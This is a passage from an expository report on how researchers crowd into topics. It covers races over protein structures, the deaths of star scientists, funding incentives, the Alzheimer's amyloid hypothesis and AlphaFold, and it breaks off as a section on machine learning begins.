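As a country adds researchers, some of them open new areas. Suppose again that λ is 0.5 within every area, and that 100 people split evenly between two equally fertile areas produce 14.1 units. If the country doubles its researchers and the newcomers open two more areas like the first two, output also doubles, to 28.3, and an estimate from national totals would put λ at 1. If the newcomers join the original two areas instead, output rises only to 20, and the estimate would be 0.5. The national estimate reflects the crowding within each area only in the second case.

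National productivity also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with research. Clancy's OECD review mentions consumers spending more on services and workers moving house less often. Within a single paradigm, the difficulty is that progress often depends on research done elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they couldn't work out whose effort to count.

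Finally, researchers choose where to work. If they join a paradigm because it is about to do well, progress and the number of researchers will rise together even if the newcomers add nothing, and the estimate of λ will be too high. If they arrive after the best results are in, it will be too low. Erdil and colleagues looked for something that had changed the amount of effort on chess programs for unrelated reasons, which would have solved the problem, but found nothing suitable.

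## Natural experiments and career records: why researchers follow the crowd

Productivity estimates are hard to interpret partly because researchers choose which topics to work on. Economists and sociologists have studied those choices using career records, races between laboratories, funding schemes and the deaths of leading scientists. Nearly all of this evidence comes from biology and medicine, where public databases record who worked on what.

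### Does a risky topic pay?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used millions of abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, to map which chemicals researchers had studied together. They classed a paper as innovative if it introduced a new chemical or a new link between chemicals, and as traditional if it returned to known links. Innovative papers were rare, and the mix of strategies changed little over time. Innovative papers were more likely than traditional ones to become highly cited, but the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish.

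A risky project can earn fewer citations on average than a traditional one and still have a better chance of becoming famous. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of traditional projects lead to a paper, with 10 citations on average, and 40% of risky projects do, with 15 citations. A traditional project then earns 8 citations on average and a risky one 6, so a scientist who needs steady output will choose traditional projects. But if 1% of traditional papers and 3% of risky ones become famous, a risky project has a 1.2% chance of fame and a traditional one 0.8%. Foster and colleagues looked at prizewinners in biomedicine and chemistry and concluded that occasional gambles of this sort would explain why anyone takes the risk. MEDLINE contains only published work, so they had to infer the risk of failure rather than count failures.

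In *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery*, also from 2015, Rzhetsky and colleagues asked whether choices that suit a career also suit science as a whole. They treated each chemical as a point in a network and each published relationship as a link. From 30 years of papers and patents, they estimated how strongly scientists prefer well-studied molecules and links between molecules that are already close together. Scientists typically built up knowledge around important molecules, and their strategy became more conservative over time.

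They then simulated thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network. Scientists' typical strategy worked well at first, when little was known, but riskier ones were much more efficient once the network had matured. Publishing failed experiments would also have sped up discovery, because other people would not have repeated them. The simulations measure efficiency by how many experiments it takes to find a given share of the links, which treats every link as equally worth finding. If scientists stay close to important molecules because discoveries there are more useful, their strategy is less wasteful than the simulations suggest.

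*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* describes a similar pattern for relationships between compounds, genes and diseases. Scientists combine only a small percentage of the known facts into new discoveries, and they do so faster when the facts started out close together in the citation network. Distortion isn't the only possible explanation, since many of the missing combinations may simply lead to negative results.

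### Racing to solve the same protein

The priority rule affects how well scientists do their work as well as which projects they choose. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled two scientists who work on the same project without knowing how far the other has got. Each decides how much to invest in getting started and then how long to work before publishing. The project's value is its potential (how much the field wants the answer) multiplied by the quality of the work. More time improves quality, but with diminishing returns. Whoever publishes first gets more of the credit.

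Another month of work improves a paper but raises the risk that a rival will publish first. Scientists therefore publish sooner when a rival is more likely, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, and when whoever publishes first gets much more of the credit. A project with high potential attracts more investment, which makes a rival more likely. The model predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects and do their worst work on them.

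Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures. Most journals have long required scientists to deposit a structure there before publishing it. To solve a structure, scientists usually grow the protein into crystals, expose them to X-rays, and adjust a model of the atoms until it fits the resulting pattern. A team in a hurry can settle for poorer crystals or stop adjusting the model too early.

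The archive makes the results of such haste visible because it scores every structure. Hill and Stein combined three scores into an index:

- resolution, which shows how much detail the X-ray data contain;
- R-free, which shows how badly the model fits the roughly 10% of the data that the scientist set aside as a test;
- the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at physically unlikely angles.

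The archive's own software calculates or checks these scores, so researchers cannot inflate them. The scores also measure the quality of a team's work separately from interest in the protein.

To estimate potential, Hill and Stein used only what a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. From more than 4,000 such variables, they used a statistical procedure to select the ones that best predicted how highly a paper would rank for citations in its first three years. The prediction explains about 18% of the variation, so it is a rough guide to importance.

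Hill and Stein studied 16,215 newly solved protein structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, comparing projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve a race, on a base of about 6%. A typical low-potential project took 1.8 years from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, and scientists finished high-potential projects about two and a half months faster. The high-potential structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The gap is still about 0.5 between projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins can't explain most of it.

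Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size reduces the gap by only about 10%, but size is only one source of difficulty. Hill and Stein's best answer is to compare other laboratories with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many different protein shapes as possible. These groups care much less about being first, and only 19% of their structures appear in a paper, against 83% for other laboratories. If difficulty fully explained the gap, the quality of these groups' structures should fall as steeply with potential as it does in other laboratories.

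In these groups, quality fell by about 0.26 standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles, compared with 0.65 in the other laboratories. The difference, about 0.4, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. The remaining 0.26 may mean that important proteins are somewhat harder to work on, or that even these groups race a little.

A more direct test gives a weaker result, since structures that were actually in a race had about the same quality as the others. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, whether or not one turns up. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more races because they are more useful in medicine, with other proteins. Scientists solved the human proteins about two months faster, but the structures were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This comparison measures the effect of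 racing only if human proteins differ in quality for no other reason, which is difficult to show. It also implies that moving from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, far too much to take literally. The comparison with structural genomics groups is better evidence.

### What the haste costs

Low quality can limit a structure's uses. Designing a drug to fit a protein usually requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and lower numbers are better). About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories do not meet that standard.

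Later versions of the same structures by other teams eventually close about 75% of the quality gap, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average to appear. The second team usually has to start again with new crystals. Hill and Stein give the example of a scientist who could reach 2.5 ångströms in a year but stops after six months at 3.0. If another team then spends a year reaching 2.5, the two have spent 18 months on a result the first scientist could have produced in 12.

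They estimated the total cost by multiplying the number of repeated structures by the cost of solving one:

| What counts as a costly repeat | Number | At $80,000 each | At $120,000 each | At $160,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeats that fully closed the quality gap | 18,963 | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Repeats with some improvement | 20,420 | $1.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.3 billion |
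| Every repeat | 54,816 | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.8 billion |

These are totals since the archive opened in 1971. The two ends of the published range, 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars, are in opposite corners of the table. The lower half of the range is more believable because the last row includes about 34,000 structures that did not improve on the original, and scientists often solve a protein again for reasons other than improving its structure. Even the first two rows are based on the assumption that haste caused every repeat. Hill and Stein offer the figures as an order of magnitude. They do not subtract the benefits of racing, which include earlier publication and harder work, or add the cost of delays to later research.

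When there were few crystallographers, they usually left a protein to whichever team had first crystallised it. Teams could still compete to grow the crystals, which was useful because success is partly luck and a second attempt raises the chance that someone succeeds. The custom discouraged duplication after that point, since a second team adds little once the first has good crystals. It broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, so a crowded field may need formal rules to replace it.

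### What losers lose, and what they fear

In the model, how much scientists rush depends on how much they expect to lose by coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured the actual loss in 1,611 races from 1999 to 2017. In each race, the losing team had deposited its structure before the archive made the winner's public, so it had finished the work independently.

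Researchers who lost a race to publish first were only 2.6% less likely to publish. They were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten top journals, and their papers received 21% fewer citations, so the winner received 56% of the pair's citations. Among papers in the same journal, the citation gap was only 4%, which suggests that most of the penalty comes from which journal publishes the second paper. Papers released within a month of each other were cited equally, while those about eight months behind lost around half their citations.

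Reputation mattered too. A well-known laboratory that beat a lesser-known one got 65% of the citations, but a lesser-known winner got only 46%. A newcomer can therefore win a race against a famous group and still receive less attention than the loser.

Losing also seemed to affect careers. Scientists on losing teams were 6% less likely to be depositing structures five years later, and their subsequent work got 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer for novices. These effects are surprisingly large for one lost race, and some of the gap may reflect differences between the teams. Hill and Stein found that race outcomes were hard to predict from the teams' records, but winners were not randomly assigned.

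Scientists expect much worse. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a promising project, and then that a rival had published the same result in *Science*:

| | What scientists expected | All structures in the data | Cases most like the survey's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
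| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Respondents may have counted kinds of overlap that don't show up in the archive, which would explain part of the gap in the first row but not the gaps in the other two.

A simple version of the race shows why these beliefs matter. Suppose a careful paper is worth 90 and a rushed one 70, and that the runner-up gets a fraction of the credit that a winner would. Two equally careful teams each win half the time. If the runner-up really loses 21%, each careful team expects 90 × (1 + 0.79) / 2 = 80.6. A team that rushes and wins for certain gets 70, so neither has a reason to rush. If the teams believe the runner-up loses 59%, being careful seems to be worth only 90 × (1 + 0.41) / 2 = 63.5, and rushing looks better. Once one team rushes, the other fears that staying careful will earn it only 90 × 0.41 = 36.9, so it rushes too. Telling scientists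 the truth about losing could improve their work without any change in the rewards. (The example ignores the fact that the penalty grows with delay, which would make it riskier to be careful against a rival who rushes.)

Teams that learned before finishing that they had lost the race took 1.4 years longer to release their work than teams that learned after depositing it. They tended to add more proteins to the paper and to write about what the protein does as well as its shape, and they more often started their own model from a related structure. Losing a race can therefore push people toward less crowded work. But the data include only teams that had already collected their X-ray data and went on to finish.

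Exaggerated fear of being scooped could also keep some scientists away from crowded problems, spreading them out more than the true rewards would. In Hill and Stein's data, the most attractive proteins still draw the most races, so fear doesn't prevent crowding. But scientists might crowd more if they knew how little they stood to lose.

### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers also follow people. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. It is hard to test whether a dominant scientist keeps other approaches out, because fields with a dominant figure may differ from others in many ways. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) gets around this problem by using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still doing research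 when they died, at an average age of 61, and about 41% died suddenly.

The researchers defined a subfield around each paper that one of these scientists had led in the five years before death, made up of the papers closest to it in content. They found those papers with an algorithm from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's search service, that compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords and does not use citations or collaborations. This produced 3,076 subfields with about 76 papers each when the scientist died.

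Subfields grow and decline even when no eminent scientist dies, so each subfield that lost one needed a comparison. Azoulay and colleagues looked in the same journal and year for papers led by eminent scientists who were still alive, then kept those with similar numbers of authors and citations and a lead scientist within five years of the same age. For example, the geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had published a paper on yeast in *Science* in 1998. One of its ten matches was a paper on the hepatitis C virus led by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching gave 31,142 control subfields, which had followed nearly the same path as the subfields that lost a scientist until the deaths.

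After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators, not counting the scientist's own papers, fell by 20.7% compared with the control subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by 5.2%, though that increase could be due to chance. The decline among collaborators and the increase among everyone else both grew over the following years.

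The extra papers by non-collaborators were disproportionately successful:

| Where the paper ranks for long-run citations | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Second quarter | +1% (could be chance) |
| Third quarter | +3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield while the scientist was alive. They took up its central questions but used ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited any of its work did not rise. The newcomers also drew on more recent research. Judging by the disruption index, they did not overturn earlier research, but that measure is too unreliable to settle the matter.

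So outsiders had approaches that proved useful to the subfield, but they did not bring them in while the leading figure was alive. This is some of the best evidence that a field can neglect good ideas, because the timing of the deaths had little to do with the state of the research. When Azoulay and colleagues looked only at sudden deaths, the estimated effect was similar but less precise.

The newcomers' success after a star's death is weaker evidence that science as a whole lost anything while the star was alive. The newcomers did not publish more in total after the death, or win more grants. They moved effort out of other subfields, where they might also have written highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that they are comparing the newcomers with the end of a star's career. The largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had already been losing momentum,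 and the same star may have done a great deal for the field 20 years earlier.

### What keeps outsiders out

The records don't support the suspicion that star scientists themselves use their power over money and journals to exclude rivals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and only another three edited journals.

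Their mere presence seems to matter more. When the dead scientist had an above-average citation record, papers by outsiders rose by 13%, compared with 4% when the scientist was less cited. The increases were 18% for scientists with more NIH funding and 1% for those with less. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders decide it isn't worth challenging a famous opponent.

A star scientist's collaborators may keep outsiders away even after the star dies. Among the more eminent stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14% after the death when few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels. When more of them had, these papers fell by an estimated 8%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Entry by outsiders was also weaker in subfields whose papers were very similar to one another (7%, against 22% elsewhere) and in those where people mostly worked with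 the same colleagues.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because death does not determine which subfields are tight-knit or well connected, and several of the differences could be due to chance. But they fit the idea that a shared approach makes a field harder to enter. Azoulay and colleagues note that such a barrier could help a young field, which may need common methods before it can build on its own results. Kuhn defended convergence on similar grounds.

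### Who pays, and who reviews

Funders decide how long scientists can go without results, and that should affect which topics scientists choose. In the earlier example of a laboratory with an unproven method, testing the method was a bad bet over two years but a good one over ten.

*Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and the economist Gustavo Manso, tested the effect of a longer funding horizon. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, funds scientists for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants usually pay for a defined project, and renewal depends on recent results. The economists compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH. They weighted the comparison so that the two groups had similar records before the Howard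 Hughes appointments.

Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also produced more flops by the standard of their own earlier work, as one would expect if they took more risks, and the topics of their papers changed more. The main weakness of the comparison is that the institute picks people it expects to do well, and its judges may see promise that publication records don't show. The appointment also brings generous money and prestige, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of longer terms. The study is good evidence that the whole package changes what scientists do, but weaker evidence that giving everyone five-year terms would have the same effect.

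Another way to change which topics scientists choose is to pay them to work where others don't, as with structural genomics groups. The proteins these groups solved had been the subject of 2.2 earlier papers on average, compared with 6.7 for other laboratories, and only 3% of their projects were in races, compared with 8%. Their published papers got about a third fewer citations, so the same choice of proteins would have counted against a scientist whose university judges people by citations.

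Grant review can also discourage unusual topics. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals at a medical school. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, measured by new combinations of subject keywords, and to proposals close to their own expertise. The second finding doesn't fit the simple explanation that experts favour their own line of work. Random assignment rules out the possibility that novel proposals went to harsher reviewers. The experiment cannot show whether those proposals deserved higher scores, because some ideas are unusual for good reason.

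Evaluators who look at the last three years of citations will undervalue highly novel papers. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied papers from 2001 and measured novelty by whether a paper cited journals that nobody had cited together before. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited after 15 years, but not in the first few years, and they appeared in less prestigious journals. A committee that must decide this year can't wait 15 years for the evidence, so the practical remedy is to give less weight to early citations.

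### How far this carries beyond biology

The racing results depend on three features of structural biology: researchers largely agree on which proteins are important, coming second carries a penalty, and extra time reliably produces better work. Such agreement is doubtful in fields where people are still looking for the right questions, and extra time does not reliably improve work whose quality depends on a lucky insight. Hill and Stein therefore ran a survey experiment in structural biology and other fields, including ecology, optics, condensed-matter physics and social psychology. They contacted nearly 100,000 people and received 8,237 complete responses.

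Some respondents were told that a rival was probably working on the same project, and others that there was probably none. In every field, those who expected a rival said they would finish sooner, and in most fields they also said they would do fewer checks. Among 309 structural biologists surveyed separately, the planned time fell from 17 months to 11, while the number of checks fell by only 3.4%. In all but one of the fields, people thought a rival was significantly more likely when their project was more promising, but the effect was much larger in structural biology than elsewhere. The rush to publish therefore seems general, while the tendency for the most important work to suffer most is probably weaker outside structural biology. These answers are about imagined projects and come from the small minority who replied, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its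 size.

The findings on dominant figures are harder to extend beyond the life sciences, where most scientists work in small, fairly independent subfields, each with a few leading laboratories. In particle physics, a few very large teams control the equipment, and insiders are more likely to take over when a leader dies. In pure mathematics, people often work alone and need little from anyone else to enter a subject, so a dominant figure may have less power to keep them out. Azoulay and colleagues found effects of similar size in subfields that depend on large clinical trials, the closest match in their data to expensive shared equipment, but there were too few of these subfields to give a firm answer. They were also unsure whether the findings apply to industrial research, where companies choose problems partly by what they can sell.

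## Case histories: Alzheimer's disease and protein structure

The evidence so far averages over thousands of papers or projects. A case history follows one field for decades, so it can show how crowding helped or hurt, though not how often it does either. Alzheimer's researchers concentrated on one theory of the cause, and after 30 years this work has produced two drugs that modestly slow the disease. Researchers studying protein structure concentrated on a few experimental methods and one archive, which supplied the training data for AlphaFold. By 2020, this AI system could predict many structures about as accurately as experiments measure them.

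### The amyloid hypothesis

The brains of people with Alzheimer's contain plaques, which are deposits of a protein fragment called amyloid beta, and tangles of another protein, tau. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that amyloid deposition is "the causative agent of Alzheimer's pathology" and that tangles, cell loss and dementia result from it (quoted in *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis 2.0 for Alzheimer's Disease and Aging-Associated Cognitive Decline*).

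Researchers had good genetic reasons to focus on amyloid beta. The body makes it by cutting up a larger protein, APP, and geneticists had just found a mutation in the APP gene in families with inherited Alzheimer's. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the chromosome that carries this gene, and two-thirds of them have Alzheimer's by age 60, according to Astral Codex Ten's *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*. This is strong evidence that too much amyloid can start the disease, but weaker evidence that removing it will help someone who already has symptoms, which is what most of the trials tested.

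The hypothesis also gave the field some order, much as Franklin's theory did for Kuhn's electricians. Before it, there were dozens of unrelated theories, none of them dominant. *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease*, though critical, acknowledges that the hypothesis brought focus and was easy to explain to funders and drug companies. It also gave companies several drug targets. They could block the enzymes that cut APP, or make antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain.

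### How much of the effort it took

Measured by number of trials, Alzheimer's research was less concentrated than its reputation suggests. In *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, Guth (2026) classified 497 mid- and late-stage trials that ended between 2010 and 2026. Amyloid drugs were the largest category, with 153 trials (31%). Another 118 trials were in a mixed category that includes stem cells and lifestyle programmes, and 93 concerned the brain's chemical messengers. The effective number of topics is 5.0 across Guth's nine categories, or 6.9 if every trial in the mixed category counts as its own topic.

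Trials vary widely in size, so patients or dollars could be much more concentrated than trials. Guth reports that 11 of the 12 largest trials targeted amyloid, but that list includes only trials that their sponsors terminated. It omits, for example, two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide that enrolled a total of 3,808 people.

In *Beyond the streetlight*, Cary, Wiley and colleagues (2026) scored 24,786 genes by how strongly genetic and tissue data link them to Alzheimer's. APP ranks second, and 80 trials have tested drugs aimed at it. APOE ranks third, and one of its variants is the most important genetic risk factor for the common, late-onset form of the disease, but only two trials have tested drugs aimed at it. Of the 248 top-scoring genes, 227 have never been the target of a drug in an Alzheimer's trial. Part of the reason is that companies chose many of their targets before these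 data existed. Most of the neglected genes would also be harder to work on, because only about 10% of the top-scoring genes already had an approved drug for some condition, compared with 83% of the targets in trials.

The balance has changed in the past decade. The middle two columns below come from the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026), which describes an annual count of drugs in trials, and the last column comes from Guth's.

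| Target | Share of drugs in trials, ten years ago | Share of drugs in trials, 2026 | Share of trials that ended in 2010–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid | 33% | about 20% | 31% |
| Tau | 6% | about 20% | 5% |
| Inflammation and immunity | 6% | about 20% | 4% |

### Grants and papers

Scientists with other hypotheses say that their careers suffered. In more than two dozen interviews with a journalist, they said that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis had influenced which papers top journals published, who won grants and tenure, and who was invited to speak. George Perry, editor of the *Journal of Alzheimer's Disease*, thinks amyloid is a protective response to damage. According to Guth, Perry has said that grant reviewers gave his trainees and colleagues negative feedback because of their association with him.

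Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, a leading supporter of the hypothesis, denied to The Free Press that anyone had organized against other ideas. He called it "a competition of ideas" and said that funders and journals had rejected some of his own work. Most scientists have had work rejected, so lists of rejections from either side prove little. Other ideas could also have been shut out without any organized effort. The bioethicist Simon Kolstoe argues that competitive funding goes to those who argue best for their own approach, which entrenches them in it. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders stay away from subfields whose leaders' collaborators sit on grant panels, which also fits this explanation.

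Gatekeeping at universities can't directly explain the trials, because companies paid for most of them. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, found that the pharmaceutical industry sponsored 78% of those between 2002 and 2012. Gatekeeping might still have left companies with fewer alternatives to develop. Guth also blames the US drug regulator, the FDA, for making amyloid the safest choice for companies by accepting its removal as grounds for approval. But the FDA first did that in 2021, after all 11 of the amyloid trials on Guth's list had begun.

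### The run of failures

The often-cited 99.6% failure rate for Alzheimer's drugs comes from one approval among 244 compounds tested between 2002 and 2012. It covers every kind of drug, not only those that target amyloid. For amyloid drugs, *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* (Karran and Hardy, 2014) lists six programmes that had completed final-stage trials in the previous five years, none of which met its main goal.

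Drugs that block BACE1, one of the enzymes that cut APP, fared no better. The first of the large trials on Guth's list began in 2012. In 2014 the neuroscientist Robert Vassar warned in print that the enzyme also helps guide growing nerve fibres and keep the connections between nerve cells healthy. Companies still started two more large trials in 2016. By 2020, safety or efficacy problems had effectively ended development of all five leading BACE1 drugs (Sabbagh 2020, *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline 2020*).

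The failures were hard to learn from because each had its own explanation, and some of the explanations were good. Several early antibodies mostly bound to single amyloid molecules and did not reduce plaques, so their failure could not show that removing plaques was useless. Other results were ambiguous. In March 2019 the developers of the antibody aducanumab announced that its two large trials had met the criterion for futility, but in October they announced that one had succeeded.

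### Right theory, treated too late?

The two antibodies that won full approval do clear plaques. *Beyond the Cochrane review* (Bernath, Brosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that lecanemab slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. Donanemab slowed it by 29%, or about 0.7 points. The lecanemab figures imply that patients on placebo lost about 1.7 points and treated patients about 1.2. If decline was steady, treated patients declined as much in 18 months as untreated patients did in about 13.

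In April 2026 Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants. It concluded that the antibodies' effect on cognition and the severity of dementia was "trivial", and that future research should focus on other mechanisms. About 119 in every 1,000 treated patients had brain swelling, compared with 12 in every 1,000 on placebo. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports that defenders of the drugs replied that 15 of the 17 trials had tested failed or withdrawn drugs. This is a fair objection to judging lecanemab by the average, but lecanemab's own effect was still only 0.45 points.

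Whether 0.45 points matters to patients is a separate dispute. As a reason to doubt the approved drugs, Guth cites a 2025 finding that even a drug that stopped the disease completely would fall short of the published thresholds for a meaningful benefit in mild Alzheimer's dementia. But thresholds that even such a drug would miss can't distinguish good drugs from bad ones in trials of this length.

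Defenders argue that the antibodies would do more if patients took them earlier. In families with inherited Alzheimer's, amyloid in the spinal fluid begins to change about 25 years before symptoms are expected, and plaques appear on scans about 15 years before. By the time most trials enrol patients, their brains may already be too damaged. Bernath and colleagues point to preliminary results from a small group of people with mutations that cause inherited Alzheimer's, in whom the antibody gantenerumab seemed to delay symptoms over an average of eight years. The drug had shown no significant benefit over two to three years.

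The timing argument can excuse any failure in people who already have symptoms, but it can be tested in healthy people, in whom clearing plaques should delay the disease. Companies and the NIH are running such tests, and donanemab's prevention trial was still under way in September 2026, according to *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (Redacción Médica, 2026). Another antibody, sabirnetug, lowered amyloid in people with early Alzheimer's but missed its trial's main goal, and its maker stopped development (Walters, *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial*, October 2026).

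### Would the alternatives have done better?

Guth argues that the large amyloid trials were avoidable because somebody had published an alternative theory before each of them began. That standard is easy to meet, since the main alternative at the time of the first BACE1 trial was a laboratory finding that amyloid kills microbes. Companies have since tested several alternatives at scale, and those failed too. Semaglutide improved biological markers but not cognition, and an antibody aimed at TREM2, an immune gene linked to Alzheimer's risk, reached its target but showed no benefit. Moving the amyloid money to these ideas in 2015 would probably not have produced a better drug by now.

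Tau is the strongest candidate for a line of research that deserved more people earlier. In November 2026, *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reported interim results for diranersen, which reduces tau production. After 96 weeks, patients on one dose had declined 38% less than those who started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points, compared with 0.45 for lecanemab on the same scale. This was a mid-stage trial, and the higher doses did no better, a result that *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* (Bell, 2026) described as unexplained. Earlier antibodies against tau had failed, so more tau trials in 2010 might only have produced more failures.

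### An archive that became training data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Christian Anfinsen's experiments, which won him a Nobel Prize in 1972, showed that the sequence of the chain largely determines the shape, so a computer could in principle predict the shape from the sequence. Biologists tried to do this for nearly 50 years with limited success, while others worked out shapes one at a time by experiment.

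The Protein Data Bank started with seven structures. By 2020 it held about 170,000, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used them to train AlphaFold. Most depositors wanted to know how a particular enzyme or virus worked and had no interest in predicting structures. Races between researchers made some structures worse than they needed to be, but winners and losers still deposited their results in the same archive, in the same format.

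Crowding still limited the archive's usefulness for training. Biologists had repeatedly solved popular proteins and their close relatives, and a model learns little more from a hundred near-copies than from one. DeepMind's researchers therefore grouped similar sequences and gave each structure in a large group less weight in training. A structure from a neglected family counted for more, which is an argument for the structural genomics groups that sought out such proteins.

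The second ingredient came from separate research on how proteins evolve. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. By comparing versions of a protein from many species, researchers can find positions that tend to change together and infer that they are close in space. Researchers had this idea by the 1990s, but it worked well only in the 2010s, after gene databases had grown and statistical methods had improved. AlphaFold learned to combine this information with the known structures.

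### A contest on equal terms

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organizers obtain the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but not yet published. Teams send in predictions before the structures are public, so they can't fit their methods to the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

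The main score, which runs from 0 to 100, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. If those percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. The organizers informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results.

Rival teams simulated the physics of folding, assembled shapes from fragments of known structures, or copied the structure of a related protein. On the hardest targets, the best team's typical score stayed at roughly 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018 and scored nearly 60. By the next contest, in 2020, several academic groups had built similar methods, but a redesigned AlphaFold scored 87 on the hardest targets and 92 overall.

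DeepMind was an outsider, like the newcomers who entered subfields after a star scientist's death in Azoulay and colleagues' study. It didn't need such an opening, because it could download the data and enter the contest without persuading established researchers that its approach made sense. But it did need a lot of money and computing power, which most outsiders lack.

### What differed

Researchers found errors much faster in protein prediction than in Alzheimer's research. Entrants in CASP learned within months how accurately they had predicted the structures of dozens of proteins and how they compared with other entrants. The large trials of BACE1 inhibitors took about seven years to discredit those drugs, and CASP ran three times in the same period. Some of this difference arises because Alzheimer's takes decades to develop, so research on it can't produce quick answers.

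Rival methods in CASP also faced the same test. Alzheimer's companies mostly test their own drugs on separate groups of patients, and a drug can win provisional approval for clearing plaques, a measure on which a tau drug could never do well. Alzheimer's researchers could adopt shared tests like CASP's. Bernath and colleagues mention a platform trial that will test tau drugs alone and with donanemab, which should make comparisons easier.

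The protein archive did not commit its users to a theory of folding, so physicists and machine-learning researchers could use the same structures. In Alzheimer's research, the amyloid theory affected the tools themselves, since many trials admitted only patients whose scans showed amyloid. Protein prediction also rested on a shared theory, Anfinsen's, which happened to be right. Alzheimer's researchers now have a large open collection of genetic and tissue data too, which Cary and colleagues used to produce their scores, but they have no quick way to check predictions made from it.

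These cases are famous because of how they turned out, and choosing different ones could reverse the lesson. The theory that cholesterol causes heart disease also attracted a large share of its field's effort, and it led to statins. Few people write histories of shared databases that nobody found a use for. The lesson also depends on when the history is written. In 2016, after a decade of flat scores, protein prediction could have been an example of a crowded field making little progress. If the prevention trials succeed, amyloid may become an example of the value of persistence.

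## Machine learning: a large field that narrowed

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules people have written. AlphaFold, for instance, is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple units and adjusts the connections between them until its answers improve. Nearly all leading AI systems are now neural networks, and most use the Transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are mostly Transformers trained to predict the next piece of text. Over the past decade the field has grown, narrowed and sped up at the same time, so both sides of the debate about crowding can cite it as evidence.

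### From minority programme to consensus

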